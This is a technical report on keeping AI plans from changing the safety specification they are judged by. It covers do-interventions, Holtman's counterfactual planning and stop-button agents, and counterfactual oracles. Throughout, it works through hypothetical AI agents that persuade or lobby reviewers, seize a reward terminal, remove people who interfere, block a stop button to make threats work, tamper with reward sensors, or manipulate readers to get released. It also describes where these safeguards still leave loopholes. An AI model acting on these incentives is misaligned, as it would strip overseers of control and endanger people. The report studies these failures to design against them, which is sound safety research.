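# Evaluating AI plans as if the safety specification could not change

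## How an AI's plan can change the specification it is judged by

A safety specification is a requirement that an AI system's behaviour must meet, such as a limit on a factory's emissions or on the toxicity of a proposed molecule. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely heavily on such a specification. The system predicts the results of each possible plan, and the specification is used either to rule out plans whose predicted results don't meet it or to choose the plan that scores best. People write and revise these specifications. If the system's actions can affect those people, some of its possible plans would get the specification changed, and one of those plans may rank above every plan that leaves it unchanged.

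One remedy is to evaluate all plans in a model where the specification stays fixed whatever the plan does, so that no plan can gain by altering it. Researchers have arrived at versions of this remedy through several lines of work. A known side effect is that evaluating plans this way gives the system no reason to look after the people and equipment that keep the specification up to date.

### World model, specification and verifier

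The problem is easiest to state in the framework of guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses that term for any AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts.

The world model predicts the consequences of the system's possible actions. Formally, it takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some uncertainty does not come with known odds. The safety specification is a function that takes a world model and a policy (a rule that picks actions based on everything observed so far) and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier is an algorithm that computes, estimates or bounds that number, ideally with a proof that others can check. A system qualifies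 when the verifier's result falls within a permissible range. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so a proof about a bad model gives little assurance of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues give examples that differ widely in ambition. One is an agent that screens genetic sequences before a laboratory makes them. Its specification rules out sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and its world model relates molecular structure to disease. Another agent manages a data centre under a specification that includes compliance with laws, such as caps on computing. The difficulty already arises in this second example, because legislators can change a legal cap and the operator of a data centre may have ways to influence them.

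The formal definition treats the specification as a given function that the verifier applies to the world model, so nothing that happens in the modelled world can alter it. This assumption is harmless when a short-term plan is checked once, but it is hard to maintain over longer periods because other parts of the framework give reasons to expect the specification to change. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, which does not usually stop after its first answer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale whose top level encodes everything humans might want in all contexts, and anything below that level will presumably need amending. They suggest deploying some systems for a limited time and letting them continue only if they pass verification again. They also suggest that AI systems could help write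 specifications by proposing new ones and criticising drafts, which would give an AI a fairly direct way to influence the text.

The framework also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and its proponents expect that this will often mean modelling human behaviour. Together, these demands mean that the world model has to include the people who revise the specification and the AI's effects on them. The specification therefore becomes a variable in the model, which predicts which specification will be in force next year under each plan.

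The *specification node* is the variable in the model that represents the specification in force at a given time. The *specification machinery* is everything that determines the value of that variable and delivers it to the AI, including reviewers, their procedures, and the computers, sensors and data links they depend on. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) opens with a crude example of a safeguard that relies on physical and human machinery. A person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. Armstrong observes that this does not stop the AI from misbehaving, since it only has to take control of the explosives, the detonators or the person as well.

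### A graph with four nodes

A causal influence diagram shows the routes from a choice to its payoff in such situations. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, builds it from an ordinary causal graph, in which every node is a variable, every arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and the arrows never form a loop. The diagram adds decision nodes, which represent what the agent chooses, and utility nodes, which represent what it tries to maximise. A rule determines the value of every other node from the nodes that point into it and from chance.

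Four nodes are enough here:

plan → reviewers → specification → score

plan → score

The lower arrow shows the legitimate route, in which the AI does its work and earns points for it. The upper chain shows the other route, in which the AI's actions affect what the reviewers believe or want, the reviewers decide the specification, and the specification determines how many points a given piece of work can earn.

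Carey uses a graph of nearly the same shape to analyse a content recommender. The recommender chooses which posts to show and is scored on clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions, since a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The designers want the direct effect but object to the indirect one.

An agent has an *incentive to control* a variable when it can raise its score by changing that variable. Carey, who calls this an instrumental control incentive, tests for it by holding an optimal plan fixed but giving the variable the value it would have had under some other choice. The incentive is present if this changes the expected score for every optimal plan. Carey also proves that the graph alone shows whether the incentive is possible: it can arise exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to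 the score. Even with such a chain, the numbers in a particular case may not produce the incentive.

### A plant with a cap

In this example, invented for this report, an AI runs a plant for two periods. The specification is a cap on output, initially 10 units a period, which the plant never exceeds. The reviewers may reset the cap between the periods. The score is the number of units made minus costs, and neither of the two plans below has any costs.

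Under the plan "work", the plant makes 10 units in each period and the cap stays the same. The score is 10 + 10 = 20.

Under the plan "persuade", the AI spends the first period trying to persuade the reviewers to raise the cap, and the plant makes nothing. The AI has an 80% chance of getting the cap raised to 30. If it succeeds, the plant makes 30 units in the second period; otherwise, the plant makes 10. The expected score is 0 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26.

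"Persuade" therefore scores higher than "work", because the AI gives up 10 units for certain in return for an 80% chance of 20 extra, which is worth 16 on average. If the chance of success is p, "persuade" scores 10 + 20p, so it beats "work" whenever p is above one half. The calculation doesn't include whether the higher cap is a good idea. Carey's test confirms that the advantage comes from raising the cap. If the AI still follows "persuade" but the second cap is held at 10, its value under "work", the score falls from 26 to 10.

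A pass-or-fail check has the same weakness. A plan to make 30 units in the second period breaks the present cap, so a verifier that applies that cap will reject it. But a verifier that tests each period against the cap in force at the time will pass the plan whenever the persuasion works.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a result of similar form about an agent with a shutdown button. Their agent can give up some utility to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving its programmers. If the utility it gets after a press is low enough, the agent does better by making that sacrifice. If it is too high, the agent does better by getting the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. The motive differs a little from the one in the plant example. Soares and colleagues worry mostly about an agent that protects its current goal because a future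 version with a new goal would do badly by the old one. The plant's AI is scored against whatever cap is in force, so it gains by getting an easier cap. Either motive gives an AI a reason to influence the people who can change what it is judged by.

The obvious response is to penalize "Persuade." It leads by 6 points, so any penalty above 6 would make it lose, provided the penalty applies to what the AI actually does. Soares and colleagues object that an agent that still stands to gain from influencing its programmers will look for ways to affect their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They consider code that runs such a search dangerous even when its designers expect the search to fail. A better design would remove the agent's incentive to influence its programmers.

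### Setting the specification by hand

The do-intervention, a tool from the theory of causal models, is one way to remove the gain. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define it as replacing the rule that normally determines a variable with a constant. On the causal graph, this removes the arrows leading into the variable and keeps the arrows leading out of it, so the new value affects variables downstream but not those upstream. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same operation in their discussion of how to define harm.

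Write S for the specification node, s₀ for the specification now in force, U for the score and π for a plan. The remedy is then a rule for choosing plans:

choose the plan π that maximises E[U | do(S = s₀), π]

where E stands for the expected value. If the model has a separate specification node for each period, the intervention sets all of them.

In the plant, this means scoring both plans under do(cap = 10). "Work" still scores 20. "Persuade" makes nothing in the first period and 10 units in the second, because the edited model keeps the cap at 10 however the conversation with the reviewers goes. Its score is therefore 10 instead of 10 + 20p, which is lower than the score for "Work" and doesn't increase with the AI's skill at persuasion.

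The edit changes only the model. The reviewers at the real plant keep their authority, and if they decide on a cap of 30 for reasons of their own, the designers can enter 30 as the new s₀ and have the AI plan again. Until then, the AI plans with a model that the designers know is wrong about one thing, which is hard to reconcile with the framework's requirement of a complete world model.

How much the intervention achieves depends on the rest of the graph. In the four-node version, cutting the arrow from reviewers to specification removes the reviewers' only route to the score, so by Carey's criterion the AI has no incentive to control them. But real reviewers may have other powers. If they can also switch off the plant's electricity, the graph needs an arrow directly from reviewers to score, and the AI has a motive to keep them friendly whatever the value of the specification node.

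The Alignment Forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes an AI with one objective for when people press a button and another for when they do not. Each objective is scored under an intervention that sets the button's state, so the AI has no reason to push the button or to block it. But suppose people who try to press the button, and find that it does not go down, would try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI then does better in the "not pressed" half of its objective if it prevents them, for instance by psychological manipulation, because the intervention fixes the button but leaves people's other options in the model.

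### Why conditioning is not enough

A simpler-looking alternative is to calculate each plan's expected score *given that* the specification stays the same, written E[U | S = s₀, π], without the "do". This gives the right answer for the plant, because among the cases where the cap remains at 10, "persuade" scores 10 and "work" scores 20, as they do under the intervention. The two calculations give different answers when something else influences both the specification and the score.

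Carey illustrates the general difference with a lawn. A sprinkler is on half the time, and nine times out of ten the grass is healthy if the sprinkler is on and unhealthy if it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can conclude with 90% confidence that the sprinkler is on (P(sprinkler on | healthy) = 0.9). Someone who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 50% (P(sprinkler on | do(healthy)) = 0.5). Observing a variable gives evidence about its causes, but setting it by hand does not, because those causes did not determine the value. Knowing how often the two occur together is not enough to distinguish these cases; one also has to know which causes the other.

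Suppose the AI can exploit this difference (the numbers are again made up). The coming year will bring either a boom worth 20 points or a slump worth 0, with equal odds, and the AI cannot affect which. One of its plans is to get the reviewers to change the specification in a slump but not in a boom, for example by sending them an alarming report whenever sales fall.

Suppose we score the plan conditional on the specification not changing. Under this plan the specification stays the same only in a boom, so the slump cases drop out of the calculation and the plan scores 20. The AI has manipulated the reviewers so that the bad years are left out of the average, without making a boom any more likely. The rule was supposed to make such manipulation pointless.

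Under the intervention, the specification stays at s₀ whether the economy booms or slumps, so its staying there is not evidence about the economy. The manipulative plan then scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, compared with 20 under conditioning. An alternative plan that is certain to earn 15 would lose to the manipulative plan under conditioning but beat it under the intervention.

Researchers who study shutdown buttons describe a closely related fault as an incentive to "manage the news". Koen Holtman, who works on agent designs of this kind, points out in an online comment that Soares and colleagues showed that their own attempted design had this problem.

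### Three designs and one disagreement

Three types of design use the intervention or something close to it. In counterfactual planning, which Holtman introduced in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the agent learns from the real world but chooses its actions in an edited model of it. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system that is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it cannot gain by influencing its readers. Other agents ignore modifications to their own actions, planning as if the actions they choose will be carried out even when an overseer may override them.

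Researchers disagree about whether it is enough to remove an agent's motive to interfere with its safety measures, or whether the agent must also want those measures to work. Soares and colleagues take the second view. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and one of their criteria is that it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell the programmers about them. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise asks for an AI that wants to preserve its off-switch but has no wish to prevent or cause its use.

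Fixing the specification node does not give the AI that wish. In the plant, an AI that plans under do(cap = 10) loses nothing by taking apart the reviewers' data link for its components (a plan called "strip"), while paying for the link's upkeep ("maintain") would lower its score. An AI with no stake in the machinery is at least not trying to capture it, but leaving upkeep to somebody else works only if the machinery can survive an agent that does not care about it. More generally, Carey states that fixing a variable in the agent's objective works only if the variable is robust to unintentional influence, and when that holds remains an open question.

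## Counterfactual planning with a fixed specification

Koen Holtman designed counterfactual planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could match or exceed people at general problem-solving. He expects its builders to get its goals wrong at first. In one of his examples, the owners of an agent want it to maximise human happiness but can't find a way to write that down, so they start it with a function that counts smiling people. Once the agent exploits this by giving people drugs that make them smile, the owners send it a better function that excludes people on such drugs. This kind of repair fails if the agent has found a way to block the new function or supply its own.

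The safety specification here is a reward function, which scores what happens at each time step. The specification node is the signal that carries this function to the agent. Holtman's agent plans as though that signal will never change, even though the people around the agent can still change it.

### Two diagrams and a rule that joins them

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman describes each agent with two causal diagrams and a rule that connects them.

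The first diagram shows the *learning world*, in which the agent acts and learns. Its nodes represent the state of the environment at each time step, each action, and the record of everything observed so far. A machine learning system turns this record into a prediction function, L, which estimates how likely each next state is, given the present state and an action. Holtman calls the learning reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to the environment's real behaviour, for instance by reaching a minimum score on a test that compares the two. This standard does not involve reward, so an agent can learn accurately about its environment and still base its actions on something other than an accurate forecast.

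The second diagram shows the *planning world*, a model that the agent's computer rebuilds at every time step. It starts from the present state, uses L to predict later states, and adds nodes for the rewards. The best policy in this world is the one with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

The agent definition joins the two:

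π(o, s) = π\*ₚ(s)

Here o is the record, s is the present state, π is the agent's policy in the learning world, and π\*ₚ is the best policy in the planning world p. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. At the next step it has a longer record and a new state, so it builds a new planning world and repeats the calculation.

An agent is a factual planner if its planning world is the best forecast the learning system can produce. A counterfactual planner uses a planning world that its designers have deliberately made inaccurate. In Holtman's simplest example, the agent plans only N steps ahead although it will act forever, so it never starts a project that yields reward only after more than N steps. The designers can make such a change without looking inside the learning system L, because they specify the large structure of the planning world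 by hand and L supplies only the predictions inside it. L can therefore be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret.

### The agent that seizes its terminal

In Holtman's main example, people can use an input terminal to send the agent a new reward function while it runs. He splits the state of the environment into two parts. The first is the signal that the agent's computer receives from the terminal, represented by the node I₀ for the present and by I₁, I₂ and so on for later times. The second is everything else, including the people and the physical parts of the terminal, represented by the nodes X₀, X₁ and so on.

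He first builds a factual planner, the factual input terminal agent (ITF). Its planning world predicts the future signals along with everything else, and it calculates each step's reward with the function the terminal is sending at that step. This design is dangerous, although it looks like a natural way to make an agent follow updates.

Suppose the terminal is sending f_clips, which awards one point for each new paperclip. The agent can either make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, or use its actuators to enter a new function, f_huge, which awards 10^10000 points whatever happens. Entering f_huge earns nothing in the first step, because f_clips is still in force and the agent has made no clips. But f_huge is in force in the second step, so entering it is worth 10^10000 × γ over the two steps, while making clips is worth at most 10 + 10γ. The agent would prefer making clips only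 if its discount factor γ were below about 10^-9999.

The size of the reward also makes the agent dangerous to anyone who tries to stop it. If people guard the terminal and the agent predicts only a 1% chance of winning a fight, the expected reward from fighting is still 10^9998 × γ. Holtman concludes that ITF has a very strong incentive to take control of the terminal as soon as possible and to remove people who might get in the way.

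A penalty for manipulation would have to outweigh the same number. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) considers adding one but takes a different approach because, like Soares and colleagues, he expects the agent to look for loopholes in any penalty.

### Rerouting the arrows

The safer version is the counterfactual input terminal agent, or ITC. Holtman makes it by editing ITF's planning world so that most of the arrows leaving the future signals I₁, I₂ and so on start from the present signal I₀ instead. He also deletes the arrows from the signals to the agent's actions.

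If the agent enters f_huge in this edited world, the signal at the second step changes to f_huge, but the reward at that step depends on I₀, which is still f_clips. Holtman assumes in this example that both actions give the same second reward, r, as scored by f_clips.

| Action | First reward | Second reward for ITF | Second reward for ITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 10 clips | 10 | at most 10 | r |
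| Enter f_huge | 0 | 10^10000 | r |

For ITC, making clips is worth 10 + γr and entering f_huge is worth γr. Making clips is therefore worth exactly 10 points more, regardless of the discount factor or how large a number the agent could have typed into the terminal.

Deleting the arrows to the actions fixes a smaller problem. If later actions could depend on later signals, a signal could still affect the score through those actions. For instance, the agent might use the terminal to store a note for itself, and would then have an incentive to influence what the terminal sent.

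This gives the same score as applying do(S = s₀) to the specification node of every later period. Holtman avoids the "do" notation because he finds it poorly suited to the more complicated counterfactual worlds he wants to define. His diagrams also show that the future signals no longer have any effect, and he notes that a designer can leave them out of the planning world without changing the agent's behaviour.

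### Why the agent still follows a revision

An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change still follows a new one, because it plans again at every step. Each new planning world takes its value of I₀ from the signal the terminal is sending at that moment.

In the example of the plant with an output cap, the terminal sends a cap of 10 in the first period, so the AI plans as if the cap will be 10 in both periods. "Work" scores 20 and "persuade" scores 10, so the AI works. Suppose the reviewers then decide, for reasons of their own, to lower the cap to 5. At the start of the second period, the AI builds a new planning world with a cap of 5, where the best plan is to make 5 units. It did not try to prevent the cut during the first period, because no cut could lower its score in the planning world it was using then.

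Holtman (2019) calls an agent corrigible if it will not resist attempts by authorised parties to change its utility function after it has started running. ITC meets that definition, at least as far as its direct incentives go. This definition is weaker than that of Soares and colleagues, who also want the agent to help keep its safety measures working.

### Indifference and how to test for it

Holtman gives the property that ITC has towards its future signals an exact definition. Take a planning world p and a node X in it. Make a copy, q, in which an arbitrary probability distribution D replaces the rule that normally determines X. The planning-world agent is *indifferent* to X if

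U(p) = U(q) for every D

where U is the expected score under the best policy for each diagram. In other words, somebody could write any distribution at all over the node, and the agent could still achieve exactly the same score.

In the plant example, a factual planner's best plan is "persuade", which scores 26. With a guaranteed second-period cap of 30, it can score 10 + 30 = 40 by working, but with a guaranteed cap of 0 it can score only 10, so it is far from indifferent to the cap. The ITC version scores 20 in every case, because its planning world never uses the second-period signal.

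A designer can often establish indifference without numbers. Holtman calls a node *not on a path to value* if no chain of arrows starts at a decision, passes through the node and ends at a reward. If the agent's decisions affect such a node, the agent is indifferent to it. Holtman calls this almost a tautology for anyone who reads the diagram as instructions for a simulator. The simulator writes a value into the node, but no later step that affects the score reads it. Like Carey's criterion, the test can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists.

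This leads to a general recipe with four steps. First, the designer adds the observational records to the diagram of the learning world. Second, the designer draws a planning world that projects the agent's environment, with decision nodes for the actions and reward nodes for the goal. Third, the designer finds every path to value that passes through the nodes the agent should be indifferent to, and removes each one by deleting or rerouting arrows. Finally, the designer writes the agent definition that joins the two diagrams.

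Holtman points out that it is always possible to make an agent indifferent, but doing so isn't always useful. Deleting every reward node makes an agent indifferent to everything, but its goal then no longer affects what it does. The designer has to remove the unwanted paths while keeping the agent's behaviour useful.

The recipe has the considerable advantage that it doesn't depend on what the reward function rewards. A different line of research relies on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this approach works only if the agent is already trying to optimise a human's utility, and getting an agent to do that is a difficult open problem. It proposes another method for making goals accept updates, which, like Holtman's recipe, starts from any goal.

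### The earlier design with a balancing term

Holtman had reached the same behaviour a year earlier by another route, which built on Stuart Armstrong's work on indifference. The 2020 agent maximises an outer reward function that stays the same for its whole life. The outer function looks up an inner one, which people can replace at the terminal. Without further changes this would be ITF again, so Holtman adds a balancing term. The reward at each step is

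i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i

Here i is the inner function now on the terminal, p is the one from a step earlier, and i(x, x′) is i's score for the latest change in the world. V_p is the expected total an agent could achieve from the present state by pursuing p forever, and V_i is the same quantity for i. The two V terms cancel if nobody has changed the function, and otherwise they exactly offset what the agent gained or lost by the change.

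Suppose "persuade" succeeds in the plant and the cap goes from 10 to 30. The AI makes 30 units in the second period and the balancing term adds 10 − 30 = −20, which leaves a score of 10. If persuasion fails, the AI makes 10 units and there is nothing to balance. The plan scores 10 either way, the same as under the intervention. The AI still makes 30 units after a successful change because the balancing term depends only on the state at the moment of the change, not on what the AI does next.

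Holtman proves that this agent always takes the action that an agent with a permanently fixed inner function would take. He also proves that it is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals, provided that the terminal reports changes correctly and the signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. He admits that the second condition is hard to translate into physical terms.

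He says that ITC and the balancing-term agent behave identically, and he prefers ITC, the later construction, because it is easier to understand. The balancing term can be read as a computation that occasionally creates extra virtual worlds inside the agent, and showing that it works takes some dense proofs. The missing arrows in ITC's planning world make the same properties visible.

Holtman also simulated the balancing-term agent running a car factory. At each step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby. Its first reward function gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After the agent's sixth action the people, now worried about global warming, send a new function that takes away 2 points for each petrol car. Each act of lobbying delays this update by L steps, where L is the agent's lobbying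 power. Lobbying means building one fewer petrol car, which gives up 2 points. A full step of delay is worth 10 points, since the factory earns 20 points a step from petrol cars before the update and 10 from electric cars afterwards.

Holtman ran the simulation with eight values of L from 0 to 5. An agent without the balancing term lobbied whenever L was above 0, and if L was high enough, the people never made the update. The agent with the balancing term didn't lobby at any value, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the update arrived. This agrees with the proofs, though a toy world with three actions can't show much about a real factory. In a second toy world, Holtman let the people react to an agent that seemed to ignore its terminal, and some lobbying returned at intermediate values of L.

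Planning as if nothing will change can waste production. In another version of the factory, the agent can stop production at one particular step to build extra equipment for making petrol cars. An agent without the balancing term builds the equipment only if it will at least make up for the lost production before the update. The agent with the balancing term builds it even at the sixth step, immediately before the update, and then never uses it.

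Holtman calls this *bureaucratic blindness* and defends it. A well-run government agency keeps granting solar panel subsidies under the current policy until a new one takes effect, even if its staff know the current one is failing. Companies often tell project teams to plan as if their goals and budget will not change. A team that plans this way has no reason to spend resources lobbying senior managers to keep the project alive, and the managers stay in control. The comparison is a good one, but agencies and companies also have other people whose job is to prepare for the change, and an AI designed this way needs similar help.

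### A stop button built the same way

The safety interlock agent, or SI, applies the same idea to its operating mode. In the learning world, SI's mode is either "go" or "stop". In "go" it performs the best action from its planning world, and in "stop" it does nothing from then on. It switches to "stop" if somebody presses the emergency button, if it has run for longer than a set time, or if the total reward it expects to achieve exceeds a set limit. Holtman treats that expected total as a measure of the agent's power, and he intends the reward limit to stop an agent that is becoming powerful too quickly for people to react.

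The planning world has no operating mode. The agent may predict that somebody is about to press the button, but in the planning world it can keep acting after the press, so it gains nothing directly by preventing it. In reality, pressing the button still stops the agent, because the stopping rule lies outside the planning calculation.

### Would a rational agent remove the restriction?

Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent ought to work out that it would do better without the interlocks, and remove them. On this view, the agent's goals are in its reward function, and the interlocks hinder it from maximising that function in the long run.

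He answers that this treats two agents as one. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and that agent faces no interlocks. The agent in the learning world merely performs the actions that the planning calculation selects. It can still be described as a rational maximiser, but of a different reward function, which awards 1 point whenever the agent does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

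The first half of the answer seems right to the extent that the machine works as specified. The agent evaluates a plan to remove the interlock in the planning world, like any other plan. There, removing the interlock takes time and materials and brings no direct benefit, so the plan scores lower than getting on with the job. The safety also doesn't depend on keeping the agent ignorant. Holtman stresses that his 2020 agent has a fully accurate predictive model but chooses actions by a process that doesn't use all of it. This is an advantage over hiding a stop button from an agent, which works only until the agent finds the button.

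The second half achieves less. As Holtman acknowledges, any behaviour, including removing an interlock, is rational under a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour. The special reward function shows that "irrational" is a weak criticism, but it does nothing to prevent the design from being changed.

A later theorem, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), makes the difference clearer. For agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single stream of rewards, the paper proves that no reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a certain class of environments. These environments contain an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. ITF's situation is very similar. ITC appears to avoid this problem because its planning world doesn't count rewards under a replaced function.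 But an agent that used an accurate model to collect Holtman's special reward of 1 point a step would get more than 2 points a step by rewiring itself, and would do so unless it valued each step at less than half the one before. The real agent is safe because of the planning world it uses, and describing the agent's behaviour with a different reward function adds no protection.

So the answer depends on no other part of the machine pursuing the reward function with an accurate picture of the whole situation. Holtman is aware of this. He notes that an agent could learn a model of its own policy from the record of its past actions, and he stipulates that his agents never use such a model to build a planning world. A designer can make that choice when the planner is a separately written component, but it is harder to guarantee when planning develops inside a system through training. Holtman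 says that training a reinforcement learner on the special reward function could in theory produce a counterfactual planner, but he warns that the training times might be completely impractical. He expects to do better by adapting each existing method.

### Incentives that survive the edit

Holtman claims only that his designs remove *direct* incentives. An agent may still have an *indirect* incentive to control its stop button or terminal if doing so helps it achieve its goal in some other way.

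His example is an SI agent that makes paperclips. The agent considers threatening to kill everybody unless they help it. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that threats work better when people can't reach the stop button. In the planning world the button wouldn't stop the agent, but presumably the people there think it would, and are less inclined to give in while they can press it. So blocking the button is a useful first step for the agent.

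This can change the agent's choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ordinary work makes 100 clips, and people would make 1,000 if they gave in to a threat. They give in 5% of the time if they can reach the button and 40% of the time if they can't, and blocking the button uses up resources worth 100 clips. A threat alone yields an expected 50 clips, fewer than ordinary work. Blocking the button first yields 400 − 100 = 300, so the agent blocks it. If guards instead reach the button before the agent nine times out of ten, the chance that people give in falls to 8.5%. The plan then yields 85 − 100 = −15, so the agent chooses ordinary work.

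Holtman draws the same lesson about the race for the button. If the agent's overseers would win every such race in the planning world, the agent has no incentive to start one. If the agent has a good chance of winning, coercion may be its best plan. The expected reward may then be high enough to trigger the third interlock, which stops the agent before its first step, but if the reward is too low to trigger it, the agent has become unsafe.

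All of this is consistent with the graphical test. The operating mode is not on a path to value, and the agent is indifferent to it. But the button and the people who want to press it are part of the environment and can affect how many clips the agent makes.

ITC has the same weakness, and the incentive can be much milder than a death threat. Suppose the plant's supplier tries to predict the reviewers' decisions and stops delivering materials when it expects a lower cap. ITC's objective depends on deliveries but not on the future cap, so ITC gains by making the reviewers look unlikely to lower the cap. The easiest way to do that may be to change their minds. Rerouting the arrows from the signal doesn't help, because the supplier reacts to a forecast of the signal rather than the signal itself.

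*A shutdown problem proposal*, a LessWrong post about an agent made of subagents, has a related gap. It applies do-interventions to a shutdown button. According to the post, the proposal probably shares the usual failures of causal decision theory, for example in problems where somebody has already acted on a prediction of the agent's choice. The post suggests intervening on every simulated instance of the button as well. The supplier's forecast might be such a simulation or it might be a manager's guess, and it is hard to see how a designer would find all such guesses and set them by hand.

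Holtman suggests editing the planning world further to discourage fights. If the designers can read and change its list of objects, they can give the people there powerful weapons or allies that they don't have in reality, which will make the agent less likely to attack. He warns that this may make a real ITC agent more dangerous. Removing some of the people's real weapons from the planning world, so that the agent doesn't prepare against those weapons, combines more easily with ITC. He regards an emergency stop button on ITC's terminal as an invisible weapon of this sort.

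Another loophole is in how the reward is measured. ITC holds the reward function fixed, but a function that counts clips needs a count, usually from a sensor. The agent can raise its score by making the sensor report 10^10000 clips, and no edit to the terminal's arrows prevents this. Holtman's first countermeasure is to cap the reward at a generous estimate of what the agent could produce without tampering, such as 5,000 clips a step. Tampering with the sensor then takes as much effort as before but can gain far less reward. People will need to adjust the cap over the years, and Holtman would let them do so through ITC's terminal. For cases where the cap isn't enough, he adds alarm sensors around the clip counter and the agent's computer, and the reward function penalizes the agent for setting them off.

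Almost any agent that learns while it acts can also fail in two other ways. L may be wrong in a way that makes a harmful action look harmless, or a random exploratory action may damage an interlock. Holtman says no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero in an environment that contains people. He therefore wants several safety mechanisms in the same agent, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once. He notes that the short planning horizon, the interlocks and the input terminal can be combined in this way.

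## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

Holtman's agents keep some indirect incentives because people react to the agents' actions. An *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, affects the world through its answers alone, so its designers can try to cut off all such reactions at that one point.

An oracle can have reason to influence the people who read its answers, because what they do next can affect its reward. Suppose the plant's reviewers ask an oracle what output cap they will choose next year, and the oracle earns points for being right. A confident forecast of 30 might persuade them to choose 30. A cleverer answer might persuade the people who run the oracle to score it more generously or release it from confinement. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) designs for the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least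 one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it, earning it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate. If it never received a reward, though, it would have no motive to be accurate either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* keeps a motive for accuracy by using a random draw. Most of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and its users then read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an *erasure event*, in which the answer goes to an automated system and no person sees it. The system waits for the outcome, looks up the true value in a source the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

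Let F be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and let o be the oracle's answer. I_E equals 1 if an erasure event E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a function whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one. The expected reward is then

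E[I_E · S(F, o)] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

(An E in front of a bracket still stands for the expected value, and the E after the bar is the erasure event.) The answer has no influence on P(E), so the oracle can only improve the last factor. With the squared error, that factor splits in two:

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²

The variance term describes how much F varies across erasure events, and the answer can't change it because nobody reads the answer in those cases. The other term is highest, at zero, when

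o = E(F | E)

So the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. The oracle no longer gains anything by giving an answer that would get it released. If people read that answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero, and if they don't, the answer persuades nobody and is scored as a poor forecast.

The derivation holds only if the oracle cannot tell, while it is answering, which way the draw has gone. If it knew that people would read its answer, every answer would receive zero reward and it would have no reason to prefer an accurate one. Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask for more than one number. Users can put several questions in the same episode and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome together with its probability, using a scoring rule that gives a higher score, on average, for outcomes the oracle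 can correctly call likely.

### Which variable the design holds fixed

The counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, but it can still account for changes to the specification. An AI that plans under do(cap = 10) treats the cap as 10 forever, whereas a counterfactual oracle can forecast next year's cap. It predicts the cap that the reviewers would choose without seeing the forecast.

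A plan can influence reviewers, who can change the specification and so the score. The two designs block this chain at different points. Fixing the specification still lets reviewers affect the score in other ways, while erasure prevents the answer from affecting the score through reviewers, suppliers or anyone else. Erasure is more thorough, but it suits only a system whose work can be judged without its effects. It would not suit a system that runs a plant, because the plant can't make anything unless the system's actions have effects.

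E(F | E) is a conditional expectation, and conditioning on an unchanged specification went badly wrong in the earlier example of the boom and the slump. Conditioning is harmless here as long as a random device alone determines when to erase. The erasure then shares no cause with F, and the answer doesn't affect the erasure, so observing an erasure gives the oracle no evidence about the economy. Conditioning on the erasure therefore gives the same result as setting it by hand: E(F | E) = E(F | do(E)).

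Staff who choose when to erase would break this equality. Suppose F is 20 in a boom and 0 in a slump, with equal odds, and the staff erase 10% of answers in booms but only 2% in slumps, because they want guidance more in a slump. Five out of six erasures then happen in booms, so the oracle's best answer is about 16.7, although the true average is 10. The problem would be worse if the staff glanced at each answer before deciding whether to erase it, because the oracle could then raise its expected reward by writing answers that people are inclined to erase.

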